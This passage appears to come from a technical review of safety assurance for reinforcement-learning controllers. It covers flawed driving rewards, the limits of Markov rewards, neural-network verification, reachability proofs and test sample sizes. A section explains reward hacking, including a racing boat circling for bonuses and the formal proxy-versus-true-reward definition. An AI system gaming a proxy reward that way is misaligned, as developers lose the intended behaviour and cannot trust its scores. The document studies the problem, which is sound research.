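| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the learner behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their design process |
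| Incomplete description | No discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of the 10 papers |

One test of a reward's order of preference compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. One reward, published with the CARLA driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0.

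The reward that accepts a crash every 0.11 kilometres is for crossing a junction. It pays +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. If s is the probability of success, driving and waiting are equally good when:

0.8s − 10.1(1 − s) = −1

This gives s = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. Part of the reason is the penalty for staying parked. Without it, the reward would still favour driving if 7 per cent of attempts ended in a crash, or one crash every 0.26 kilometres.

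The strictest reward, for driving among pedestrians, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. Knox and colleagues estimate that a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still be acceptable under this reward. Their appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which would imply a crash every 0.2 kilometres, but the formula beside it gives about −2,342, which leads to their figure of one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

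These were research projects in simulators, and one of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing game. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some of the route lengths and speeds. Even so, the flaw makes the experiments hard to interpret. If a trained car crashes often, the learner may have failed to optimise the reward, or it may have successfully optimised a reward that favours crashing.

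Rewards for progress cause much of the trouble, because a car that crashes halfway keeps half the points. Potential-based shaping can reward progress without changing which policies are best. Developers choose a number Φ(s) for every state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Suppose Φ is the distance covered along the route in metres, γ is 1, and Φ is zero whenever an episode ends. The car gains 500 points over the first 500 metres, but loses all of them if it crashes there. It gains nothing overall by driving in circles. It also loses its points when it arrives, so developers must reward arrival separately.

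*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey of driving rewards, found no comprehensive way to validate them other than the eight checks. It describes some of these checks as impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes programs that search for dangerous scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks.

### Reward hacking

A policy can score highly on a reward and still do badly at what its developers wanted. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards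 are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π increases the proxy return but reduces the true return. Suppose the true crash return is −9,994, but the developers train with −10. If the faster route has a 1 per cent probability of a crash, it scores 5.84 under the proxy and −94 under the true reward. The safe route scores 5 under both, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

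Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward.

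That example involves a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy that chooses its actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

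Developers therefore cannot expect a simplified reward to agree with the true one about every policy. But the definition counts any disagreement, even between policies that training would never produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, in which hacking occurs only if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict. A policy that isn't hacking by this definition can still be unsafe. If the true reward includes travel time, for example, a car could crash more often than human drivers and still match their return by being faster.

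### Requirements that no reward can express

The examples so far assume that the reward can register a breach when it occurs. A standard reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

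A medical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient needs exactly one dose a day, in the morning or the evening, and the policy's state is only the time of day. Let g₁ and n₁ be the rewards for giving and not giving the dose in the morning, and g₂ and n₂ the same for the evening. A morning dose alone must score higher than two doses:

g₁ + n₂ > g₁ + g₂, so n₂ > g₂

But an evening dose alone must score higher than no dose:

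n₁ + g₂ > n₁ + n₂, so g₂ > n₂

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so even an enormous penalty cannot express the rule. Such numbers do exist if the state also records whether the patient has already had a dose.

Abel and colleagues describe a milder case in which only one of four policies is unacceptable. For example, a vehicle might be allowed to enter an unsafe zone on either of two legs of its route, but not on both. If the three acceptable policies all have the same return, the unacceptable one must have that return too. A small penalty for each entry ranks the unacceptable policy last, but it also ranks avoiding both zones above entering one, a preference that isn't in the requirement.

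Policies can also differ only in states they never reach. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can rank such policies, because they have the same value. This affects requirements for emergencies, such as stopping after a steering failure. If the steering never fails in the simulator, a policy that would stop has the same return as one that would accelerate. To train and test for this requirement, developers have to make the steering fail in some episodes.

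For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that they do not give general conditions for when one exists. Adding history to the state helps with rules about sequences, but not with limits on probability. A reward can then penalise a vehicle for spending more than 20 seconds in unsafe zones, but a limit of "at most 1 mission in 100" applies across many missions, so the penalty still only weighs each violation against other rewards.

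### Ranking the requirements

Engineers can rank their requirements instead of choosing one penalty, for example by putting safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. A simple reward based on this ranking gives each mission 4 points for avoiding a crash, 2 for reaching the target and up to 1 for comfort. A mission with a crash then scores at most 3, which is less than any mission without one.

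The ranking of missions does not carry over to policies. Suppose one policy crashes in 10 per cent of missions, for a score of 0, and gets all 7 points in the rest. Its average is 6.3. A policy that never crashes and never reaches the target, but is perfectly comfortable, averages 5, so the reward gives a higher average to the policy that crashes.

Ranking the policies themselves, first by crash probability and then by everything else, would keep the vehicle parked, because the smallest reduction in crash probability would outweigh any benefit. A workable ranking needs a threshold, which makes safety a constraint again: policies must first meet the limit of 1 crash in 10,000, and are then ranked by how often they reach the target, and then by comfort.

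### Reward machines and rewards compiled from logic

For rules about sequences, developers can use a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state. The machine for the daily dose has three states: no dose, one dose and two doses. At the end of the day, it outputs a reward of 1 if it is in the "one dose" state and 0 otherwise. As with the drone's landing rule, the policy receives the machine's state as an extra input.

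A developer normally has to design the machine and write a labelling function, the code that determines whether an event such as "dose given" has occurred. Mistakes in this code can change the requirement without changing the machine. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, automate both steps. Their formulas use first-order temporal logic, which can contain numerical conditions directly. For a car that must pass a checkpoint and then reach a goal at (0.2, 0.08), the formula is:

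F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F((x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.08)² < 0.03²))

A program replaces each numerical condition with a symbol and translates the result into an automaton. During training, a solver checks which conditions are true at each step, and the automaton changes state accordingly. The car receives a reward only when it completes the task. An engineer can trace the reward to a single line of logic, but someone still has to check that the line matches the requirement.

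Such rare rewards make learning difficult, so Olivieri and colleagues combined two ways of generating extra training data. One copies each recorded experience but changes the automaton's state, for example to show that the car has already passed the checkpoint. The other treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. In the hardest parking task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular space at the correct angle. Over 20 runs of each method, only the combination learned a successful policy. On a simulated robot arm, no method clearly had the highest success rate.

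The formulas in these experiments contain no forbidden regions, although the framework can express them and the paper gives an example. The results measure only whether the car or arm reached its goals in time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else also gives a collision the same score as a late arrival.

Discounting creates a further problem for a safety rule. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Suppose a safe path takes 150 steps, while a risky one takes 75 but ends in a crash half the time. The discounted returns are 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.221 for the safe path and 0.5 × 0.99⁷⁵ = 0.235 for the risky one. A perfect learner would therefore choose the risky path and break the rule half the time, even though the developers translated the formula correctly.

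### Which formulas a learner can master

Even without discounting, some formulas cannot be learned with a guarantee from a bounded number of samples. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin consider algorithms that, with high probability, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible, using a number of samples that can be bounded in advance for every environment of a given size. They prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

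The objective "never crash" is not finitary. Suppose two actions look the same, but one causes a crash with probability q each time and the other never does. A policy that keeps choosing the first will almost certainly crash eventually. The learner needs about 1/q attempts to notice the difference, so no fixed number of attempts is enough for every q.

"Never crash in the next 1,000 steps" is finitary. If the learner is allowed to fall short of the best probability by 1 percentage point, it can ignore any per-step risk q below 0.00001, because the total risk over 1,000 steps is then below 1 per cent.

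One reply to the theorem is that real missions have a limited length. A drone with a 30-minute battery that makes one decision per second can make at most 1,800 decisions per flight, so its landing rule becomes finitary once the formula covers a single flight. Learning may still require an enormous number of samples, and the guarantee applies to an algorithm designed to provide it, not to the neural-network training that most developers use.

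Another reply is to assume more about the environment. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, then 7,000 attempts at the action have a less than 0.1 per cent chance of missing a possible crash. But this assumption rules out the one-in-a-million events that safety engineers often worry about most. Developers could also discount the future, but that weakens the requirement.

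### Refining a formula that is too coarse

A finitary formula can still give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that rewrites such formulas. AutoSpec uses the language SpectRL, in which developers specify regions to reach, conditions to maintain on the way, and sequences or choices of these tasks. Each formula becomes a graph whose edges are separate tasks, much like the drone's sub-policies and handover points.

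When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec studies sample runs and tries four kinds of change. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each in a simulated building:

| Change | Problem in the test | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Part of the target was a trap | 15% to 85% |
| Enlarge the forbidden region | The shortest path used a dangerous passage | 30% to 75% |
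| Add a waypoint | The route was too long for one policy | 20% to 90% |
| Shrink the starting region | Some starting states could not lead to the goal | 40% to 80% |
| Add a route through another region | The direct path was blocked | 0% to an unstated rate |

The first two rows show the same kind of change. AutoSpec only tightens regions or adds routes that obey the original conditions, and Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. AutoSpec can therefore make the task easier to learn without relaxing the rules. However, the proof does not ensure that the new formula includes a hazard the engineers left out of the original.

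A higher success rate does not always mean a safer system. When AutoSpec shrinks a starting region, the vehicle may still start in the excluded states. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time from half of its starting states and never from the rest, so its overall rate is 40 per cent. Excluding the states where it always fails doubles the rate, but the vehicle is no safer unless something prevents it from starting in them.

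In a larger test with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from nearly 0 to about 60 per cent with DiRL, a learner that explores one edge at a time. AutoSpec could not help another learner, LSTS, which spreads its attempts across all the edges, because some edges had no successful runs to learn from. When the researchers randomised the building's layout, DiRL alone reached about 20 per cent and DiRL with AutoSpec about 60 per cent. The average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

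Ambadkar and colleagues set a high target of 99 per cent in these tests to make improvements visible. They calculated overall success by multiplying the success rates for the edges. As with the labyrinth policies of Neary and colleagues, that product can overstate overall success if one policy finishes in states that are difficult for the next.

### What engineers can require of a reward

A reward sets trade-offs between outcomes, so its designers should write down what those trade-offs are. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined deducts 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time. A car that is certain to run out of time therefore receives no larger a final penalty for crashing. A table comparing the rewards for different outcomes would have revealed this before training. The table should also give the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending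 an episode, because these all affect the trade-offs.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward function in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million. At that price, saving 30 cents' worth of a passenger's time justifies a risk of death of up to 1 in 39 million. Many people would dispute this trade-off, but expressing it in money makes it explicit.

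Each reward term should also trace to a requirement. In the sepsis study by Jia and colleagues, the penalty on dose changes above 0.75 traces to the hazard of a sudden change in dose. A term that traces to no requirement, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, is a training aid. Developers should keep it separate so that they can check whether it changes which policies are best. If a requirement has no term in the reward, the engineers should be able to point to the constraint, shield or backup controller that enforces it.

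Finally, engineers should evaluate the policy by counting the events that the requirement limits. Developers can choose whichever penalty trains the best policy. A policy trained with a crash return of −500 meets the limit of 1 crash in 10,000 trips if it crashes once in 20,000, whereas one trained with −9,994 exceeds the limit if it crashes once in 5,000. If developers adjust the reward after seeing the counts, they need new test missions, because they may have fitted the reward to the old ones.

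## Checking the requirement by proof

Counting crashes in test missions shows how a policy behaved in those missions. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, including some that testing would miss, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings. Engineers have to decide whether to prove a property of the network alone or of the closed loop, in which the network's commands change the state it reads next.

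### A correct network can still crash the car

Take a car whose brakes slow it by up to 5 metres per second squared, and a toy network that reads only the distance d to a stationary obstacle. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and outputs the braking b:

h₁ = max(0, 50 − d), h₂ = max(0, 40 − d), b = 0.5 × (h₁ − h₂)

It does nothing beyond 50 metres, brakes harder as the car gets closer, and brakes fully from 40 metres onwards.

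A property of the network alone has the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". One example is that the network commands full braking at every distance of 40 metres or less, which is true because h₁ − h₂ is always 10 at those distances.

A property of the closed loop has the form "from every starting state in this set, the system never enters the failure set". Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the obstacle and the network updates its command continuously. Braking at b over a short distance x reduces v², the square of the speed, by 2bx. Braking therefore reduces v² by 50 between 50 and 40 metres from the obstacle, and by up to another 400 over the last 40 metres. At 20 metres per second, v² is 400, so the car stops 5 metres short. At 22 metres per second, v² is 484, so the car hits the obstacle at √(484 − 450), or about 5.8 metres per second, although the network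 brakes fully from 40 metres.

Proving a stronger property of the network would be enough. If engineers have already computed the unsafe region, they can try to prove that the network's command never takes the car into it from outside. The toy network would fail this test because its command does not depend on speed.

### Bounding a network over a box of inputs

Suppose the network must brake by at least 2 metres per second squared whenever the obstacle is between 30 and 44 metres away. Interval arithmetic checks this by passing the whole range through the network, one layer at a time:

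- h₁ lies between 50 − 44 = 6 and 50 − 30 = 20.
- 40 − d lies between −4 and 10, so h₂ lies between 0 and 10.
- b lies between 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and 0.5 × (20 − 0) = 10.

The true range of b is 3 to 5. The calculated range is too wide because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at 44 metres, with the highest h₂, which occurs at 30 metres. A lower bound of −2 neither proves nor disproves the requirement. If the 30–44 metre range is split into 30–35, 35–40 and 40–44 metres, the same arithmetic gives lower bounds of 2.5, 2.5 and 3, which prove the requirement.

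Linear relaxation avoids the splitting here by keeping d in the formulas. If the input z of a unit max(0, z) ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most:

u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₂, this upper limit is 10(44 − d)/14. The input of h₁ is positive throughout the range, so h₁ is exactly 50 − d. Substituting both gives:

b ≥ 0.5 × (50 − d − 10(44 − d)/14)

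The right-hand side is lowest at 44 metres, where it equals 3. The bounds are rarely this tight in a large network, because each unit that could be on or off adds some error.

A satisfiability solver instead searches for a counterexample, here a distance between 30 and 44 metres at which b is below 2. Each unit is either active, so that its output equals its input, or inactive, so that its output is zero. Once the solver has set every unit as active or inactive, only linear equations and inequalities remain. In the example, h₁ is always active. If h₂ is active, b is 5. If h₂ is inactive, d is at least 40 and b is at least 3. In both cases b is at least 2, so the requirement holds.

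### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Their solver allows temporary violations of the rule that links a unit's input to its output, corrects them step by step, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. It will still be too slow for some networks, because the problem is NP-complete and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

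Katz and colleagues tried their proof method on 45 networks of 300 units each, which made up an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speeds and courses of two aircraft as input and outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. They proved, for example, that networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never output it when that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

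These properties concern only the networks, so proving them does not establish that two aircraft would miss each other if one followed the advice. Developers also trained the networks differently from most RL policies. Engineers had already solved a Markov decision process and stored the score of every action in a table. The table was too large for aircraft computers, so developers trained networks to reproduce it (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

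### Following the loop forward

To prove a closed-loop property, a program can calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach:

1. Start with the set of possible starting states, often a box.
2. Bound the network's commands over that set.
3. Use the plant model, the equations for the car or aircraft, to enclose every state those commands could produce up to the next decision.
4. Check that the enclosure does not touch the failure set, then repeat from the new set.

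Each enclosure may be too large but never too small, and the excess can accumulate. Suppose a drone corrects half its altitude error every second. An initial error of up to 1 metre shrinks to about a millimetre after ten seconds. A crude program that treats the error and the correction as unrelated adds an error between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a bound of 1.5 metres after one second. After ten seconds, the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 metres. The calculated set of altitudes soon includes the ground, even though the drone is stable.

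Better programs keep track of how the command depends on the state. They can also split the starting set into smaller boxes, as in the braking example, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096 boxes.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report the latest results of an annual friendly competition between such programs. Four took part (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), with 12 benchmark systems and the same hardware for everyone. These are some of the results:

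| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | All four proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach took 135 s and CORA 412 s; JuliaReach could not prove it |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach took 67 s and JuliaReach 825 s; CORA was undecided |
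| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach 3,466 s; JuliaReach was undecided |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA took 227 s, for a reduced starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach were undecided |

The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Some of the proofs also cover less than they seem to. For the pole on a cart, CORA's starting set covered 40 per cent of the specified range in each of four dimensions, or under 3 per cent of the specified volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after its users cut six ranges to a hundredth of their size, leaving a trillionth of the volume.

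Most of the controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the robot's and the docking spacecraft's controllers as trained by RL. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated flights looked stable, but the set CORA calculated "explodes over time", which the report attributes to the nonlinear speed limit.

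For the robot, developers made the proof easier by training the second controller on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

Disproving a requirement can be much quicker than proving it, because one trajectory that violates it is enough. Three programs each found a violation in less than 7 seconds in a model of an aeroplane with 12 state variables.

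### Certificates and their separate check

The sets in the competition cover a few seconds of operation. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It uses the same idea as a control barrier function, but it concerns the commands the trained policy actually issues, not the commands available to it. The certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
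- B is negative in every failure state.
- If B is zero or positive now, it stays so under the policy's command.

For the toy network, B can be the amount by which the network will reduce v² before the obstacle, minus the current v². Beyond 50 metres, B is 450 − v². Braking reduces both terms equally, so B never changes. A car that starts beyond 50 metres at 20 metres per second has B = 50 and can never reach the obstacle while moving, because B would then be negative.

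Few real policies have such a convenient formula, so developers train a second network to act as B. They sample many states and penalise it wherever it breaks a condition. Even if it breaks none in the samples, it is only a candidate, because it could still break one in a state they didn't sample.

Training might produce the candidate d − v²/10, which is the car's margin under full braking. When the car is 45 metres from the obstacle and moving at 21 metres per second, the candidate is positive, at 0.9 metres. But the toy network brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared there, so the margin falls at 10.5 metres per second and soon becomes negative. The car eventually hits the obstacle at about 1.9 metres per second.

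A solver therefore has to check the three conditions over every state in the operating domain, using the bounds and case splits described above. If it finds a violation, the developers add that state to the training data and try again. The candidate becomes a proof only when the solver establishes that no violation exists. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that certificates let developers reason about single steps instead of whole trajectories, but that someone has to find the certificate and then check it.

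### Model checking a policy with probabilities

No one can prove that a crash is impossible if a rare tyre slip could cause one. The drone's requirement allows 7 losses of separation in 10,000 encounters, so its engineers need an upper bound on the probability of losing separation in an encounter. Probabilistic model checking calculates such bounds for models with a finite number of states.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a finite model of a trained policy in its environment by grouping similar states into cells. The model records where the system could go from each cell, and with what probability. Because states in the same cell can behave differently, a cell may have several possible sets of transition probabilities. The model checker assumes the worst one each time:

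P_k(c) = max over t of Σ t(c′) × P_{k−1}(c′)

Here P_k(c) is the highest probability of failure within k steps from cell c, and t is one of the possible sets of transition probabilities. P is 1 in a failure cell, and P₀ is 0 in every other cell.

To establish that the result is an upper bound, engineers must show that the model covers every real state in a cell and every command the policy might issue there. For each such state and command, the cell must have an option that leads to the right cells with the right probabilities.

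Suppose a car at 16 metres per second normally needs 16 metres to stop, but needs 32 metres in the 1 stop in 100 when its tyres slip throughout. One cell covers every case in which the policy starts braking between 30 and 36 metres from the obstacle. A sound model gives the whole cell a crash probability of 0.01, because a car that starts braking at 31 metres will crash if its tyres slip throughout. A model that represents the cell by its midpoint, 33 metres, gives a probability of zero, which is wrong for that car. Splitting the cell at 32 metres would confine the 0.01 probability to the nearer part.

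If the policy itself is random, the probability of each command also varies within a cell. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this by giving each transition a range of probabilities.

### Repairing a policy that fails the check

A failed proof often identifies the states that cause the failure, but changing the policy's last command before a crash may be too late to prevent it. Retraining can fix one failure and introduce others. Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a method that changes the policy only in selected parts of the state space.

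ReachECO repairs policies that divide the state space into cells and issue one command throughout each cell. It follows the reachable set forward until a command could lead to failure, then searches for another command that avoids the failure. If there is none, it goes back a step and searches for an earlier change that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver searches for one set of commands that satisfies all the repairs. ReachECO then repeats the forward check from the earliest step affected. It returns either a policy that passes or "unknown".

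The researchers prove that any policy the method returns as safe is safe in the model. They also prove that the method finds a repair if one exists among the commands it tries, within the accuracy of its enclosures and provided the solver does not time out.

They tested the method on three systems:

| System | Before repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another (5 policies) | Collisions in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs | All five proved safe for unlimited time |
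| Spacecraft docking (3 policies) | The worst policy was unsafe in 24 per cent of runs from the starting set | All three proved safe until docking, in 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car avoiding two obstacles (1 policy) | No unsafe runs in 1,000, but failed the proof | Proved safe after 42 seconds, with 39 cells changed |

In the car-following test, the repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because the reward penalised collisions. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a conventional network with a reward for keeping its distance. None of the five runs produced a network that avoided all collisions in simulation.

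ReachECO took about 2 seconds when the researchers supplied the unsafe region and 19 seconds when they supplied only the failure set. In the slower test, the only alternative command it tried was full braking, so someone had to know the safe response already. Searching over 11 commands was infeasible for a starting set of that size.

The model also makes a collision easier to avoid than it would be in real traffic. The lead car holds a constant speed, and the relative acceleration can reach 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity. A car closing at 20 metres per second could stop closing within 2 metres, compared with 40 metres for the ordinary brakes in the earlier examples.

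The docking proofs cover more than 850 one-second steps and a larger starting area than the competition's. One policy needed no changes, and the worst needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. But Kresse and colleagues trained these policies in a form that is easier to analyse, and the competition's own network remains unproven. Their analysis also doesn't cover what the spacecraft does after it comes within 0.35 metres of the target in each direction at a permitted speed.

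A policy that fails in 3 runs out of 1,000 on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failure. The proof may therefore have found a rare failure in the third system, or its enclosures may have been too large. The researchers could not tell which, but changing 39 cells dealt with either possibility. They name larger systems as the main remaining challenge, since none of these three has more than four state variables.

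### Safety nets

Another way to deal with a network's errors is to list them. A safety net combines a network with a table of all the inputs for which the network gives the wrong answer. At each decision, the software checks the table for the input and uses the network only if the input is not there.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the ACAS X systems that issue horizontal and vertical advice. They compared the networks with the original decision table at every point of a grid:

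| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Every grid point was checked, so the combined system agrees with the original table at all of them. This would also be true with a less accurate network, but the list of errors would be longer.

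The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table for the real ACAS X that needs at least 4 GiB, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points, so a plain table with one byte for each piece of advice would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. A plain table for VCAS would take 35 MiB, against 223 MiB for the safety net. They estimate that a more compact error table would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, which is less than the plain table. They also caution that their sizes do not predict those of a full system.

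Between grid points, the software uses the advice for the nearest grid point. HCAS divides the full circle of bearings into 41 values, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. A real bearing can then differ from the nearest value by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that puts the other aircraft about 790 feet to the side of the position for which the advice was computed. The agreement at the grid points does not establish that the advice is still right for the aircraft's actual position.

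For an earlier ACAS Xu safety net, developers covered the inputs between the points by dividing part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and using a fast bounding program to check that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box. They sent undecided boxes to slower solvers, including Reluplex, and stored in the table any that still failed. That version fixed the aircraft's speeds at one pair of values, and the new HCAS also fixes both speeds, at 200 feet per second.

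### What a proof leaves open

Every proof takes some things as given. For the toy network, the proof that the car stops 5 metres short fails if any of these change:

| Part of the proof | Assumption | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | The brakes deliver what the network commands | They deliver 80 per cent of it | The car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s |
| Sensor model | The distance reading is exact | It is 6 metres too high | The car hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s |
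| Starting set | The car starts at 20 m/s | It starts at 22 m/s | The car hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s |
| Requirement | Only the obstacle matters | A lorry is close behind | The car stops in time, but the lorry may hit it |

Small details of the plant model can reverse a result. In the competition, three programs proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its target range in time, using a model in which the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth program, immrax, used a model with continuous updates and found that the same controller misses the deadline.

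The plant can also include people, such as a pilot. One VCAS test starts with one aircraft descending towards another at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the descending aircraft stays out of the near-collision zone if its pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. It enters the zone if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

The competition gives each controller the exact state of the system, so the proofs don't cover sensor errors. Engineers can account for a bounded error by widening the network's input box at every step, but this also makes the reachable set grow faster. A camera is much harder to account for, because that requires a model of every image each state could produce.

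The starting set has to match the states in which the system enters service. The competition's quadrotor starts level, with no rotation. If another policy hands over the quadrotor while it is tilted, the proof does not apply, so the other policy's contract should require a level handover.

Christensen and colleagues treat the original decision table as correct when they set the requirement. If the table contains bad advice, their safety net reproduces it exactly.

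The proof software can also contain mistakes. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI tools to help derive the enclosures for motion between decisions, and say they reviewed all such work. An enclosure that missed a reachable state would invalidate the proof, so an independent check of these formulas belongs in the assurance case.

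A proof cannot support a claim stronger than the reliability of its assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that the drone never loses separation within its operating domain, but 1 encounter in 1,000 falls outside it. Without evidence about those encounters, they must assume that all of them could end in a loss of separation. The resulting bound of 10⁻³ exceeds the policy's limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴, even though the proof is correct.

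## Checking the requirement by testing

Tests can cover what a proof leaves out, such as real sensors, real weather and encounters missing from the model. But no number of successful encounters shows that a policy never fails. Engineers can only claim, with a stated confidence, that its failure probability is below a limit, and they need more encounters to support a stricter limit.

### How many encounters a claim needs

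Suppose a policy loses separation with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. It gets through n encounters without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough encounters that a policy exactly at the limit would pass at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

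For small p, this is roughly 3/p. The drone's limit of 7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter therefore requires about 4,280 encounters without a failure. Pai's formula gave 31 million, mainly because it is designed for estimating the rate to within a fixed tolerance and does not account for how rare failures are. That figure was also calculated for 99.9 per cent confidence, at which the failure-free test needs about 9,900 encounters.

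If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 6,780, the smallest n for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The engineers have to choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan for 4,280 encounters and extend the test only when they see a failure, a policy exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The longer test is less likely to reject a good policy. A policy whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit fails the shorter test 26 per cent of the time and the longer one 8 per cent.

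A backup controller relaxes the policy's limit and so shortens the policy's test, but engineers must also show how often the backup misses:

| Design | Policy's limit | Encounters without a policy failure | Policy failures the backup must catch in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,280 | None |
| Backup misses at most 20 per cent | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 855 | 14 |
| Backup misses at most 1 per cent | 7 × 10⁻² | 42 | 299 |

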